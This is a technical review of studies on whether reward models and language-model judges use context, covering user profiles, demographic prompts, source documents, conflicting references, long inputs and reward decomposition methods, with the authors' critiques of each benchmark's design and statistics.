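The difference in coverage between the two responses is by far the largest, but the chosen responses also scored higher on all three measures of general quality in every subject area, by 0.27 to 0.67 points. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two responses are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. A reward model only has to pick the better response, so even a small difference in quality can help it if it is consistent.

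### The headline score leaves out the profile

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in the main results, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions, and scored 72.36% on arts and 75.51% on society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%, and InternLM2-7B, a much smaller scalar reward model, scored 66% to 75%. Ma and colleagues present these results as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization.

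However, in the main test the models saw only the question and the two responses, not the user's profile. The 75.94% accuracy therefore measures how often a model can guess what the user wanted without a profile. It doesn't measure whether the model would use a profile if it had one.

Ma and colleagues attribute the models' scores, which were far above 50%, to an overlap between what individual users want and what makes advice good in general. Their example supports this. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and one of the aspects is communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation with her. The rejected response, which had to avoid that aspect, suggests changing the focus of the research and never answers the question, so a reader can tell which response is better without seeing the student's earlier posts.

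So the construction probably lowers general quality by itself, because an answer that has to leave out what the person asking most wants to know will often be worse for anyone who might have asked. This would also explain the lower helpfulness ratings.

Differences in style seem less important. Simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" could identify the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time, so some stylistic difference exists. But when Ma and colleagues had every response paraphrased, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. (The accuracies before paraphrasing differ from the main results by up to 6.5 points, which makes this check a little less reassuring.)

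With the true aspects in its input, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues treat the remaining gap of more than 20 points as room for better personalization, and some of it surely is. But the aspects were also the instructions for writing the responses, so supplying them comes close to label leakage. It is unknown how many of the aspects a careful reader could infer from ten earlier posts, so the best achievable score with the profile could be well below 98%.

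### Raw posts and inferred criteria

Ma and colleagues tested the profile separately. Adding the raw posts to the input lowered the reward models' average accuracy below the level without a profile. They then trained a language model, which they call a planner, to list likely aspects based on the question and the posts. Replacing the posts with this list restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without a profile.

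This fits the pattern on RPR, where models did better with a stated criterion than with a scenario that implied it. Ma and colleagues attribute the harm done by raw posts more specifically to a mismatch between training and testing. Ordinary reward models learn from prompts and responses, so ten old posts on other subjects are unlike their training data.

A lack of training with user profiles may not fully explain why reward models use them poorly. Ma and colleagues trained five types of personalized reward model on two base models. Adding a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 with Llama 3.2 3B, where one method lost about 5 to 7 points in every subject area. The experiment isn't decisive, because the training profiles were short summaries of Chatbot Arena users and differed from the test profiles. The Bradley-Terry models also received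 some information about the user even in the condition labelled as having no profile.

The responses themselves may also be a cause. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both from the same profile, with instructions to incorporate the user's interests. In the doctoral student's case, the rejected response mentions ethnomusicology and open-source ethics, both taken from the student's history, while the chosen response mentions neither. A reward model that favours responses resembling the profile could easily score the rejected response higher. Substituting another user's posts would help separate the two explanations, because it would keep the unfamiliar format but remove most of the resemblance.

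It is also unclear how much the user's history contributes to the planner's success. The planner was trained on more than 24,000 questions with known aspects, so it may have learned what people generally want from a given kind of question. Measuring the history's contribution would require a comparison with a planner that is given only the question.

### Six models are too few

Ma and colleagues also test whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used six scalar reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and, separately, to train that language model with reinforcement learning. A larger model then judged the responses by the users' aspects. The table ranks the six models, with accuracy averaged over the three subject areas.

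| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Rank for best of 16 | Rank for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The rank correlation with the benchmark is 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training. Two older sets of personalized comparisons had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the data can't show that any of these benchmarks is predictive, or that one predicts better than another.

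Ma and colleagues answer this concern by noting that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs. That makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but it doesn't increase the number of models in the correlation. One model, InternLM2 1.8B, strongly affects the result. It came last on the benchmark, close to chance, but second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

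The training runs also omitted the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, and some went badly wrong. For example, training with InternLM2 20B reduced the language model's score on arts questions from 0.123 to 0.007. So the ranking may partly reflect how easily the language model could exploit each reward model's errors. The benchmark accuracies come from the test without profiles, so even a strong correlation would not show that the ability to use a profile matters.

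### Demographic prompts and survey answers

A demographic label is a far thinner description of a person than ten posts. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether such labels bring reward models closer to the opinions of the groups they name. Elle gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, scored every answer option, and converted the scores into shares:

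share of option k = e^(r_k) / Σ e^(r_j).

A prompt offset cancels out in this formula because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Elle compared the shares with each group's answers, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

The demographic information came in one of three forms: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. Elle reports that most models agreed more closely with the target group without the added information. It also reports almost no statistically significant effects, yet in its own tests all three forms changed agreement with p < 0.001. The effect sizes were only 0.064 to 0.148, so a fairer summary is that the prompts had a small, detectable effect that did not reliably bring the models closer to the group.

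This is only moderate evidence of context neglect, because the measure could miss real changes in preference. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of two answers. A reward gap of 0.4 in favour of that answer would predict a share of about 60%, while a gap of 3 would predict 95%. A reward model could therefore use the prompt to identify the group's favourite answer and still match the group's split poorly. And if two groups answer a question in similar proportions, even a model that used the label perfectly should change its scores very little.

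In Elle's second experiment, the labels did influence some models. The experiment used StereoSet, a collection of sentences that fit or contradict a stereotype. With demographic prompts, two of the five models became more likely to reward the stereotyped sentence, one became less likely, and two changed little. Elle ran these experiments in 2024 on models that are now well behind the best available, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

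### True, scrambled and missing profiles

None of the studies above compared a user's own profile with somebody else's. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) ran a control of this kind on data from a Chinese AI assistant. Each profile contains seven facts about the user: how they tend to give feedback, their age group, the price range of their phone, how often they use AI, their stage of life, the type of place they live in and their level of schooling. A program turns these facts into a sentence, which might describe a well-educated, working-age adult in a major city who tends to be critical of responses.

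Hong and colleagues trained a language model as a preference model to serve as the evaluator. They used pairs of responses in which the second came after a user had asked the assistant to try again, and assumed that the second was better. They then had seven assistants answer 1,000 requests twice, once with the user's profile and once without. They kept these responses the same and varied what else they gave the evaluator.

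Without a profile, the evaluator preferred the profile-free response in 62.5% of comparisons. With the true profile, the figure fell to 54.8%. A scrambled profile removed 57% of this shift. The effect can be split up as follows:

- The total shift is 62.5 − 54.8 = 7.7 percentage points.
- The part that depends on having the right profile is 0.57 × 7.7 = 4.4 points.
- The remaining 3.3 points also appear with a scrambled profile, which would put the evaluator at about 59.2%.

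More than two-fifths of the 7.7-point difference between the true profile and no profile is apparently due to the presence of profile text, whoever it describes. Researchers who compared only these two conditions would have attributed the whole difference to knowledge of the user.

The 3.3 points are a rough estimate of the effect of the text. Silent and light givers of feedback make up 65.6% of the users, so a scrambled profile will often be partly correct, and some of the 3.3 points may reflect genuine fit. But a scrambled profile can also contradict the profile that the personalized response was written for, which would make that response look worse and hide some of the text's effect.

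The experiment has no human labels, so it also doesn't measure whether the evaluator's verdicts became more accurate. To measure accuracy, Hong and colleagues built a separate test of 800 pairs in which a real user had preferred one response, and sorted the pairs by what made that response better.

| Reason the response was better | No profile | True profile | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
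| Recognized the user's current state | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Inferred an underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Matched the preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| Respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

The profile helped mainly with style, both for the trained evaluator and for the 18 general-purpose language models that Hong and colleagues tested as judges. On average, the evaluator and these models gained 10.7 points on style and changed by less than 2 points in each of the other categories.

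Hong and colleagues' human annotators identified the preferred style 80.7% of the time from the conversation and responses alone, more often than the evaluator did with the profile. The conversation evidently contained most of the clues, so the profile may have helped the evaluator as much by making up for its weak reading of the conversation as by adding new facts about the user.

Further checks suggest that the evaluator responds to the content of profiles. A placeholder with no information changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facts changed it by 7.26 points overall and 17.36 points on style. The 3.3 points from scrambled profiles therefore probably don't come from simply adding a sentence. However, the placeholder test used different pairs and measured accuracy, where changes in opposite directions cancel. The evaluator may also respond to the content without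 interpreting it correctly. When Hong and colleagues tested more strictly whether it matched responses to a user's technical skill, they found no significant effect in 258 pairs.

Even when given the true profile, the evaluator preferred the response written without a profile slightly more often than not. Length may be part of the reason. Six of the seven assistants wrote shorter responses when they had a profile, and the assistants that shortened theirs most tended to lose most often. If the evaluator generally prefers longer answers, the profile's effect on its judgment would have to outweigh that preference for the shorter, personalized response to win.

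### Identical responses under different demographic prompts

Reward models should sometimes ignore a user's profile. For example, a good answer to a question about formatting a spreadsheet does not depend on the user's gender. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer.

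A Skywork reward model reportedly gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. That result alone could reflect a prompt offset, an equal shift in the scores of all responses to a prompt. Such an offset would cancel in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method Demir and colleagues used, because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

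But the increase was larger for responses that the language model had written for white or male prompts in the first place. An offset can't produce that pattern, because an offset is the same for every response. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Response | Score, female prompt | Score, male prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the female prompt | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Written for the male prompt | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

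The reward model scores the two responses equally when a woman asks. When a man asks, both scores rise by 0.2, and the second rises by a further 0.3. The shared increase is harmless within a single prompt, but the extra 0.3 would train a language model to answer men and women differently, even on questions where gender is irrelevant.

Demir and colleagues keep the offset out of their own comparisons by scoring both responses under the same prompt, after a program changes words such as "she" and "her" to match that prompt. If the responses to the male prompt still score higher, the difference must come from the responses or from the rewording.

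A reward model that ignored demographic details would pass a test that swapped them only where they were irrelevant, but it would fail on a medical question where the right advice depends on the patient's sex. Demir and colleagues therefore test their trained language models separately on pairs where the demographic detail is relevant. They report that their method reduces unwarranted differences between answers while the models still adapt them when the detail matters.

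## Source documents, stated facts and long inputs

Source documents differ from user profiles in that they affect which response is correct rather than which one suits a person. If a contract gives tenants 30 days' notice, a summary that says 60 days is wrong, even if it is well written. To judge that summary, a reward model has to find the clause, compare it with the response and give it priority over anything learned in training. Each step can fail independently, and a wrong verdict doesn't show which one did.

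### ContextualJudgeBench

Xu, Bansal and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on this kind of context (*Does Context Matter?*, 2025). Each of its 2,000 items has a request, a document and two responses. Five of its eight parts involve answering questions from retrieved text, and three involve summaries. The documents average about 1,050 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest have nearly 10,000.

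The judges' instructions set out an order of priorities:

1. Refusal: a response that declines to answer should win only if the document doesn't contain the answer.
2. Faithfulness: if both responses answer, the better one is the one whose claims the document supports.
3. Completeness: if both are equally faithful, the better one covers more of the essential information.
4. Conciseness: if they are also equally complete, the better one has less superfluous material.

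Each pair differs mainly on one of these points. Some pairs come from existing human ratings of several responses to the same document. For others, a language model wrote or altered a response. For example, it made an answer less complete by cutting the lines that relied on some citations and expanding other lines, which kept the length similar.

In one faithfulness item, the document covers the 2015 NBA draft. Both responses correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves as holders of the first pick, but one adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers' picks that the document doesn't support. A judge that chooses this response may have failed to use the document and so missed the unsupported claim, or it may have detected the claim but failed to follow the order of priorities by favoring the extra detail.

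### Consistent accuracy

Judges often favour a response because of its position, so Xu, Bansal and colleagues ran every item twice, swapping the responses the second time. Consistent accuracy is the share of items on which a judge picks the better response both times. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% on average, and one that always picks the first response scores 0%.

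Scalar reward models score each response separately, so the order of the responses makes no difference and the chance level is 50% rather than 25%. A generative judge with a consistent accuracy of 55% could have an ordinary accuracy anywhere from 55%, if its verdict never depends on the order, to about 78%, if it is never wrong in both orders.

Swapping the responses also doesn't create a reversal pair, because the document and the right answer stay the same. A judge could get some items right without the document, for instance if an invented claim looks implausible. The main results don't include a run without the documents.

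The tests covered 11 models trained as judges and nine general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the consistent accuracy, in percent, of five of them.

| Part | Skywork Critic 70B | SFRJudge 70B | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answer in document | 82.4 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Refusal, answer missing | 11.2 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 48.4 | 52.0 |
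| Faithfulness, questions | 48.0 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 84.4 | 72.0 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 47.6 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 59.2 | 50.4 |
| Completeness, questions | 36.8 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| Completeness, summaries | 41.4 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 63.7 | 60.6 |
| Conciseness, questions | 21.6 | 44.7 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.9 | 36.1 | 22.5 | 27.0 | 26.2 |
| Average | 39.6 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 55.3 | 51.9 |

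The two refusal rows together give a rough test of whether a judge uses the document. If a judge behaves the same way whether or not the document contains the answer, its two scores should add up to no more than 100, because it can't prefer both the answer and the refusal in the same pair. Skywork Critic's scores add up to 93.6, as expected from a judge that almost always prefers an answer to a refusal. o1's scores add up to about 144, as do DeepSeek-R1's, so their verdicts probably depend on the document. The test is imperfect because the two parts use different questions, and the invented answers in the second part may look worse even without the document.

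Training a model to judge may make this problem worse, as Xu, Bansal and colleagues also suggest. Llama-3.1-70B, which had no such training, scored 48.0% when the answer was missing, higher than any of the 11 trained judges.

### Missed facts and misapplied criteria

The low conciseness scores are weak evidence that judges neglect context. In the question-answering part, the better responses average 116 tokens and the worse ones 281, so a judge that favours longer responses would score far below 25%. The faithfulness scores are better evidence of whether judges use the document, because the document determines which claims count as supported.

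The researchers tested how much the order of priorities matters by giving judges only the criterion that decided each item. Scores rose only slightly overall, with the largest gains on conciseness and on refusals when the answer was missing, so confusion about priorities explains only a small part of the errors. Judges still changed their verdicts almost as often as before when the responses swapped places.

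A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong criterion. For six of the models, GPT-4o checked whether the explanation for each correct verdict used the intended criterion. Counting only verdicts that passed this check lowered consistent accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The models usually applied the intended criterion when judging refusals and faithfulness, but often did not when judging completeness or conciseness.

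MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model that checks claims against a document, scored 83.2% on faithfulness in answers and 70.4% in summaries. These scores are about level with o1's on answers and well above o1's on summaries, but the comparison favors MiniCheck because it scores each response separately, which gives it a higher chance level (50%).

### Reward models and retrieved documents

Xu, Bansal and colleagues did not test scalar reward models. An earlier benchmark, *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs, including cases where the retrieved documents conflict or don't contain the answer.

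Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, later tested 14 open language models and several specialist reward models, including the scalar model Skywork-Reward, on 373 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. Accuracy was only slightly above 50%. Most of the models favoured shorter responses, so they did better on conciseness and worse on completeness and refusal, roughly the opposite of the generative judges' pattern.

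The scoring method probably explains part of this. For the ordinary language models, the score was the sum of the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Each log-probability is negative, so every extra token lowers the total. If tokens average −1, a 60-token response scores −60 and a 100-token response scores −100, regardless of the document's content.

Franzone and colleagues also built a legal test from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they made three contexts that contained the relevant passage among nine distractors and three that contained only distractors. Declining to answer is therefore wrong when the passage is present and right when it is absent. This is close to a reversal test, except that language models wrote new responses for each context.

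### When the stated fact contradicts the model's knowledge

A judge may also find a fact but not use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer to mark as correct or incorrect. The judges did not have to search for the reference, because it was in the input. The study then replaced the reference with a false one. The judges had to mark the candidate by the reference, so a candidate that matched the false reference counted as correct.

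For each reference, the judges graded one candidate that matched it and one that didn't. The table gives their accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions where the effect was especially large. A random swap uses another answer of the same general type, and a plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer.

| Judge | True reference → random swap | True reference → plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
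| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% fits a judge that accepts an answer only if it is both true and matches the reference, and is probably not the result of guessing. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found the largest drop where a false answer matched a false reference. A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score about 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the false one, and the false reference would make both verdicts wrong. Llama-3.3-70B must have departed further from the reference than GPT-4o, since its 36.2% is possible only if it accepted the true answer, against the reference, at least 28% of the time.

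When the researchers chose a false reference that matched a judge's own mistaken belief, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the judges could make the comparison but neglected the context. The safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested showed similar neglect when the definition of "safe" changed.

Lee and colleagues' own results count against their claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of language-model judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and reasoning removed most of Qwen3-30B's drop. Some of the random swaps are also absurd, such as one that gives a person who never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. In ordinary use, a judge might be right to treat such a reference as possibly mistaken.

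A reference can help a lot when it is correct and the judge is weak. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (November 2026) tested small "decision models", which output a probability for each option without writing any text. GPT-5.6 wrote a reference answer for each prompt, and the decision models checked whether each response's final answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, a test of hard correctness judgments, this raised the accuracy of the model Kev-4B from 66.6% to 88.0%.

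Much of the gain presumably comes from GPT-5.6's own judgment, as with the rubrics that strong models wrote for weaker judges. On RewardBench 2, which covers more than final answers, the same method lowered the strongest decision model's accuracy from 87.0% to 81.8%.

### Accuracy on long inputs

A judge given a long document first has to find the relevant passage. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, built Long-RewardBench to test judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. It has 1,000 pairs and 900 rankings of two to four responses. The questions come from existing long-document datasets. Language models wrote the responses, often with part of the document removed or distracting text added to make one response worse. Automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, determined the labels.

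The table gives accuracy on pairs, in percent, by input length in thousands of tokens. Con-J and Selene Mini are generative judges.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 41.4 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
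| Con-J 7B | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J 7B after LongRM training | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Selene Mini 8B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Selene Mini 8B after LongRM training | 64.1 | 53.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 81.7 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that even strong judges do no better than chance beyond 4,000 tokens. They base this mainly on a smaller experiment with document questions and synthetic reasoning problems. In the table, however, two of the large models did best on the longest inputs, possibly because the tasks change with length. Question answering makes up 46% of the benchmark's items at 128K but 12% at 4K, so comparing the table's columns doesn't isolate the effect of length.

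Context neglect alone also can't explain the scores near zero. A judge that ignored the document but always picked a response would be right about half the time. OffsetBias accepts only about 8,000 tokens, and Con-J was designed for 32,000. Tang and colleagues found three kinds of failure in the judges' outputs: answers in the wrong format, verdicts unsupported by the document, and explanations that contradicted the verdict. Only the unsupported verdicts could be due to context neglect, and even those might come from a failure to find the right passage.

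### What LongRM's training changed

The researchers trained the judge in two stages. In the first stage, they cut each document down to the passages needed for the judgment and had a strong model judge the responses from this short version. They then put the irrelevant text back and trained the judge to reach the same verdict from the full document. In the second stage, they trained the judge to prefer verdicts that agree with the explanations given for them.

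Con-J's average accuracy over the six lengths rose from 30.7% to 58.4%. Much of that gain must come from giving usable answers more often, since it had scored 0.8% at 128K. Selene Mini started above 50% at every length, so its results better show how judgment changed. Its average rose about 7 points, from 56.5% to 63.9%. Two scalar reward models, which can't get the answer format wrong, gained only about 2 points from an adapted version of the training.

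The shortened documents could also help separate neglect of a passage from failure to find it. Suppose a judge reads the rental contract from the start of the section and wrongly prefers the summary that says 60 days. If it gets the pair right when given only the notice clause, it probably failed to find the clause in the full contract. If it still prefers 60 days, the problem is in comparing the clause with the response or accepting what the clause says. Tang and colleagues used the short versions to make training data and didn't report this comparison.

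Newer models do better on long inputs. Subramanian reran 243 of the benchmark's pairs, at lengths from 4K to 64K tokens, and GPT-5.6 scored about 81% at every length. Kev-4B fell from 78.0% at 4K to 44.4% at 64K, although the 64K figure is based on only nine items. Another decision model, d1-ultra, scored 45.9% overall but 73.8% on the items that fitted its 32K window, so most of its apparent weakness came from its limit on input length. For the smaller models, Subramanian recommends retrieving the relevant passages before asking for a verdict.

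### Facts that make a stereotyped answer correct

Reward models often learn to avoid answers that look biased, but a document can make such an answer correct. Suppose a user asks which of two hospital workers, Maria and David, is the nurse:

| What the document states | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Maria and David work at the same hospital. | The document doesn't say. |
| Maria is a nurse and David is a surgeon. | Maria |
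| David is a nurse and Maria is a surgeon. | David |

"Maria" is a guess based on a stereotype until the document states her job. After that, it is the correct answer, and a reward model that still prefers "The document doesn't say" is not using that evidence. David's version of the document is also necessary, because otherwise a model could do well by choosing the stereotyped answer whenever the document mentions the two jobs.

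*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026; first released in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*) looks for a related trade-off. It turns five datasets on safety, morality, ethics and bias into preference pairs, tests 27 models and studies five reward models in detail.

Two kinds of pair come from StereoSet. One item begins "My professor is a Hispanic man" and continues with a stereotyped sentence ("He came here illegally"), an anti-stereotyped one ("He is a legal citizen") or an unrelated one ("The knee was bruised"). Comparing the stereotyped sentence with the anti-stereotyped one measures bias, while comparing it with the unrelated one measures whether the reward model prefers a sentence that follows from the context.

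Four of the five reward models preferred the stereotyped sentence to the unrelated one in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, preferred the unrelated sentence in 56%. OffsetBias-8B, a reward model outside the five that was trained with data meant to reduce bias, preferred the unrelated sentence in 69%. Across 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more tended to have a weaker preference for the relevant sentence, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

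This is evidence of a trade-off with relevance, which is a weaker requirement than agreeing with a stated fact. The context doesn't establish that the professor came illegally, so the test can't show whether a reward model would accept a stereotyped answer that a document supports.

The trade-off also depends heavily on the prompt. The original prompt was just the first sentence, with no request. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence, InternLM2-7B preferred the stereotyped sentence to the unrelated one in about 87% of pairs, much like the other four. It also stopped favouring anti-stereotyped sentences, preferring them in 45% of pairs, down from about 59%. The researchers warn that a reward model like InternLM2-7B could rank relevant responses too low when choosing the best of several. They didn't test this, and most real prompts do contain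 a request.

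## Why training can leave context out, and experiments that change it

Reward models recognize off-topic answers very reliably but use the details of a request much less reliably. Ordinary training may explain part of this. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the model can't predict from the prompt alone which one people chose. It can often predict the choice from the responses alone, because one of them may look better under almost any prompt.

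Suppose the longer response wins in 80% of pairs. A model that looks only at length does best by scoring the longer response higher by a fixed Δ = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Its average training penalty is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each response a 50% chance of winning. The table shows how these numbers change as responses alone become more informative. The last column, 1 − σ(Δ), measures how strongly training on a pair where the longer response wins still pushes the model to increase Δ.

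| Labels that fit a response-only rule | Best fixed gap | Average penalty | Pull of a pair that fits the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the last row, 95% of the pairs have lost nine-tenths of their influence on training before the model has learned anything from the prompt. Each of the remaining 5% has a strong influence, but they are few, and the model can also lower its loss on them by memorizing them.

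A rule based only on the responses would fail if the same two responses appeared under many prompts with different winners. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary datasets rarely contain such cases. There are so many possible responses that nearly every pair appears only once, under one prompt.

Mao and colleagues also looked for the effect in a finished model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The reward gaps between the paired responses stayed centred on their original values. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, tests based on gaps cancel any shift shared by both responses, so this result is compatible with the large score drops they found under wrong prompts.

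The unchanged gaps are less clearly wrong. If a prompt asks how to cook rice and both responses are about hash tables, neither helps, but a reader forced to choose might still pick the better-written one. The experiment suggests that the gaps come mostly from the responses, but a fairer test of context neglect would use prompts that both responses could plausibly answer.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

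Mao and colleagues divide a score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

The prompt-free reward r₂ depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward r₁ is the rest of the total reward. The reward gap divides in the same way, into Δ₁(x) and Δ₂. Infinitely many splits are possible, because any amount added to one part can be subtracted from the other, so the method requires a rule for choosing one.

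Their rule comes from information theory. Verdicts based on r₁ should reveal nothing about which response the model prefers on average over prompts, and verdicts based on r₂ should contain no information from the specific prompt. A useless solution also meets these conditions, with an infinite Δ₁ that gives the same verdict every time. Mao and colleagues exclude it by making the prompt-related verdicts as varied as possible. They prove that the best solution satisfies, for each pair of responses,

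average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − Δ₂) = 1/2.

In other words, once the prompt-free gap is subtracted, the model favours the two responses equally on average. The left side falls steadily as Δ₂ rises, so a binary search can find Δ₂ without a second reward model.

The three invented models from the hash-table example show what the rule does. Assume that novices and experts are equally common:

| Model | Gap for novice | Gap for expert | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gaps |
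|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 and 0 |
| Smaller gap | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 and −0.4 |
| Reversal | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 | +1.1 and −1.1 |

When the two contexts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap equals m, the general lean defined earlier for reversal pairs, and the prompt-related gaps are +d and −d.

With real data, it is harder to decide which prompts to average over. Mao and colleagues weight each prompt x by how likely it is to have led to the two responses, y₁ and y₂. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to P(x)P(y₁, y₂ | x), where the second factor is the probability of generating the responses from that prompt. If both responses are about hash tables, prompts about hash tables therefore get most of the weight.

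If the dataset contains only one such prompt, the average covers little else, and the formula counts nearly the whole gap as prompt-free even for a model that used the prompt carefully. Mao and colleagues accept that the split depends on the data as well as the model, so a large prompt-free gap may indicate context neglect but doesn't measure it. A large prompt-free gap can also be justified, since a response full of errors is worse under almost any prompt.

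### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training examples. At each step, they calculate the prompt-free gap in favour of the chosen response for a batch of pairs, sort the pairs into a low and a high group, and train on the low group. They put the high group back for a limited number of later tries. The low group includes pairs with negative prompt-free gaps, where the model's general preference contradicts the label.

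The first tests used two artificial datasets and a reward model built from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one dataset, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the model quickly developed a large preference for longer responses, regardless of the prompt. The new method trained more on pairs whose chosen response was shorter. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, though it was still below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety. Training more on these pairs partly offsets the 80:20 imbalance, so the model may have improved by relying less on length without relying more on the prompt.

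The second dataset is more relevant because it contains something close to reversal pairs. Mao and colleagues copied training pairs, then swapped the labels and added a sentence to the prompt in each copy. The sentence asked for a response "as short as possible" if the original winner was longer, and for one as long as possible otherwise. A model that used the sentence could get both versions right.

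| Training | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 52.0% |
| With the reversed copies, ordinary training | 46.4% |
| With the reversed copies, new method | 51.6% |

Under ordinary training, the model developed a general preference for the responses that had originally lost. The new method avoided this, but RewardBench can't show whether the model learned to follow the added sentence. Mao and colleagues explain that their method favours the original pairs, which are harder to learn, and a model that learned little from the reversed copies would also score about 52%. Their plots are better evidence, because both kinds of pair ended up with mostly positive prompt-related gaps, as expected if the model was using the sentence. The number of pairs it got right in both versions would show whether it was.

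They trained larger models on 300,000 comparisons from ordinary data. They compared their method with *RRM* (2024), which adds responses from other examples to the training pairs so that features such as length and formatting are equally common among preferred and rejected responses.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
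| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

These are again RewardBench averages, so they measure general accuracy. The language models trained or filtered with the new reward models also improved. For example, when a reward model picked the best of 32 responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. None of these results directly measures context use. RewardBench doesn't pair the same two responses with a second prompt that reverses the label, and a model can become more accurate on it by dropping a bad general preference.

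### Data that teach the model to ignore context

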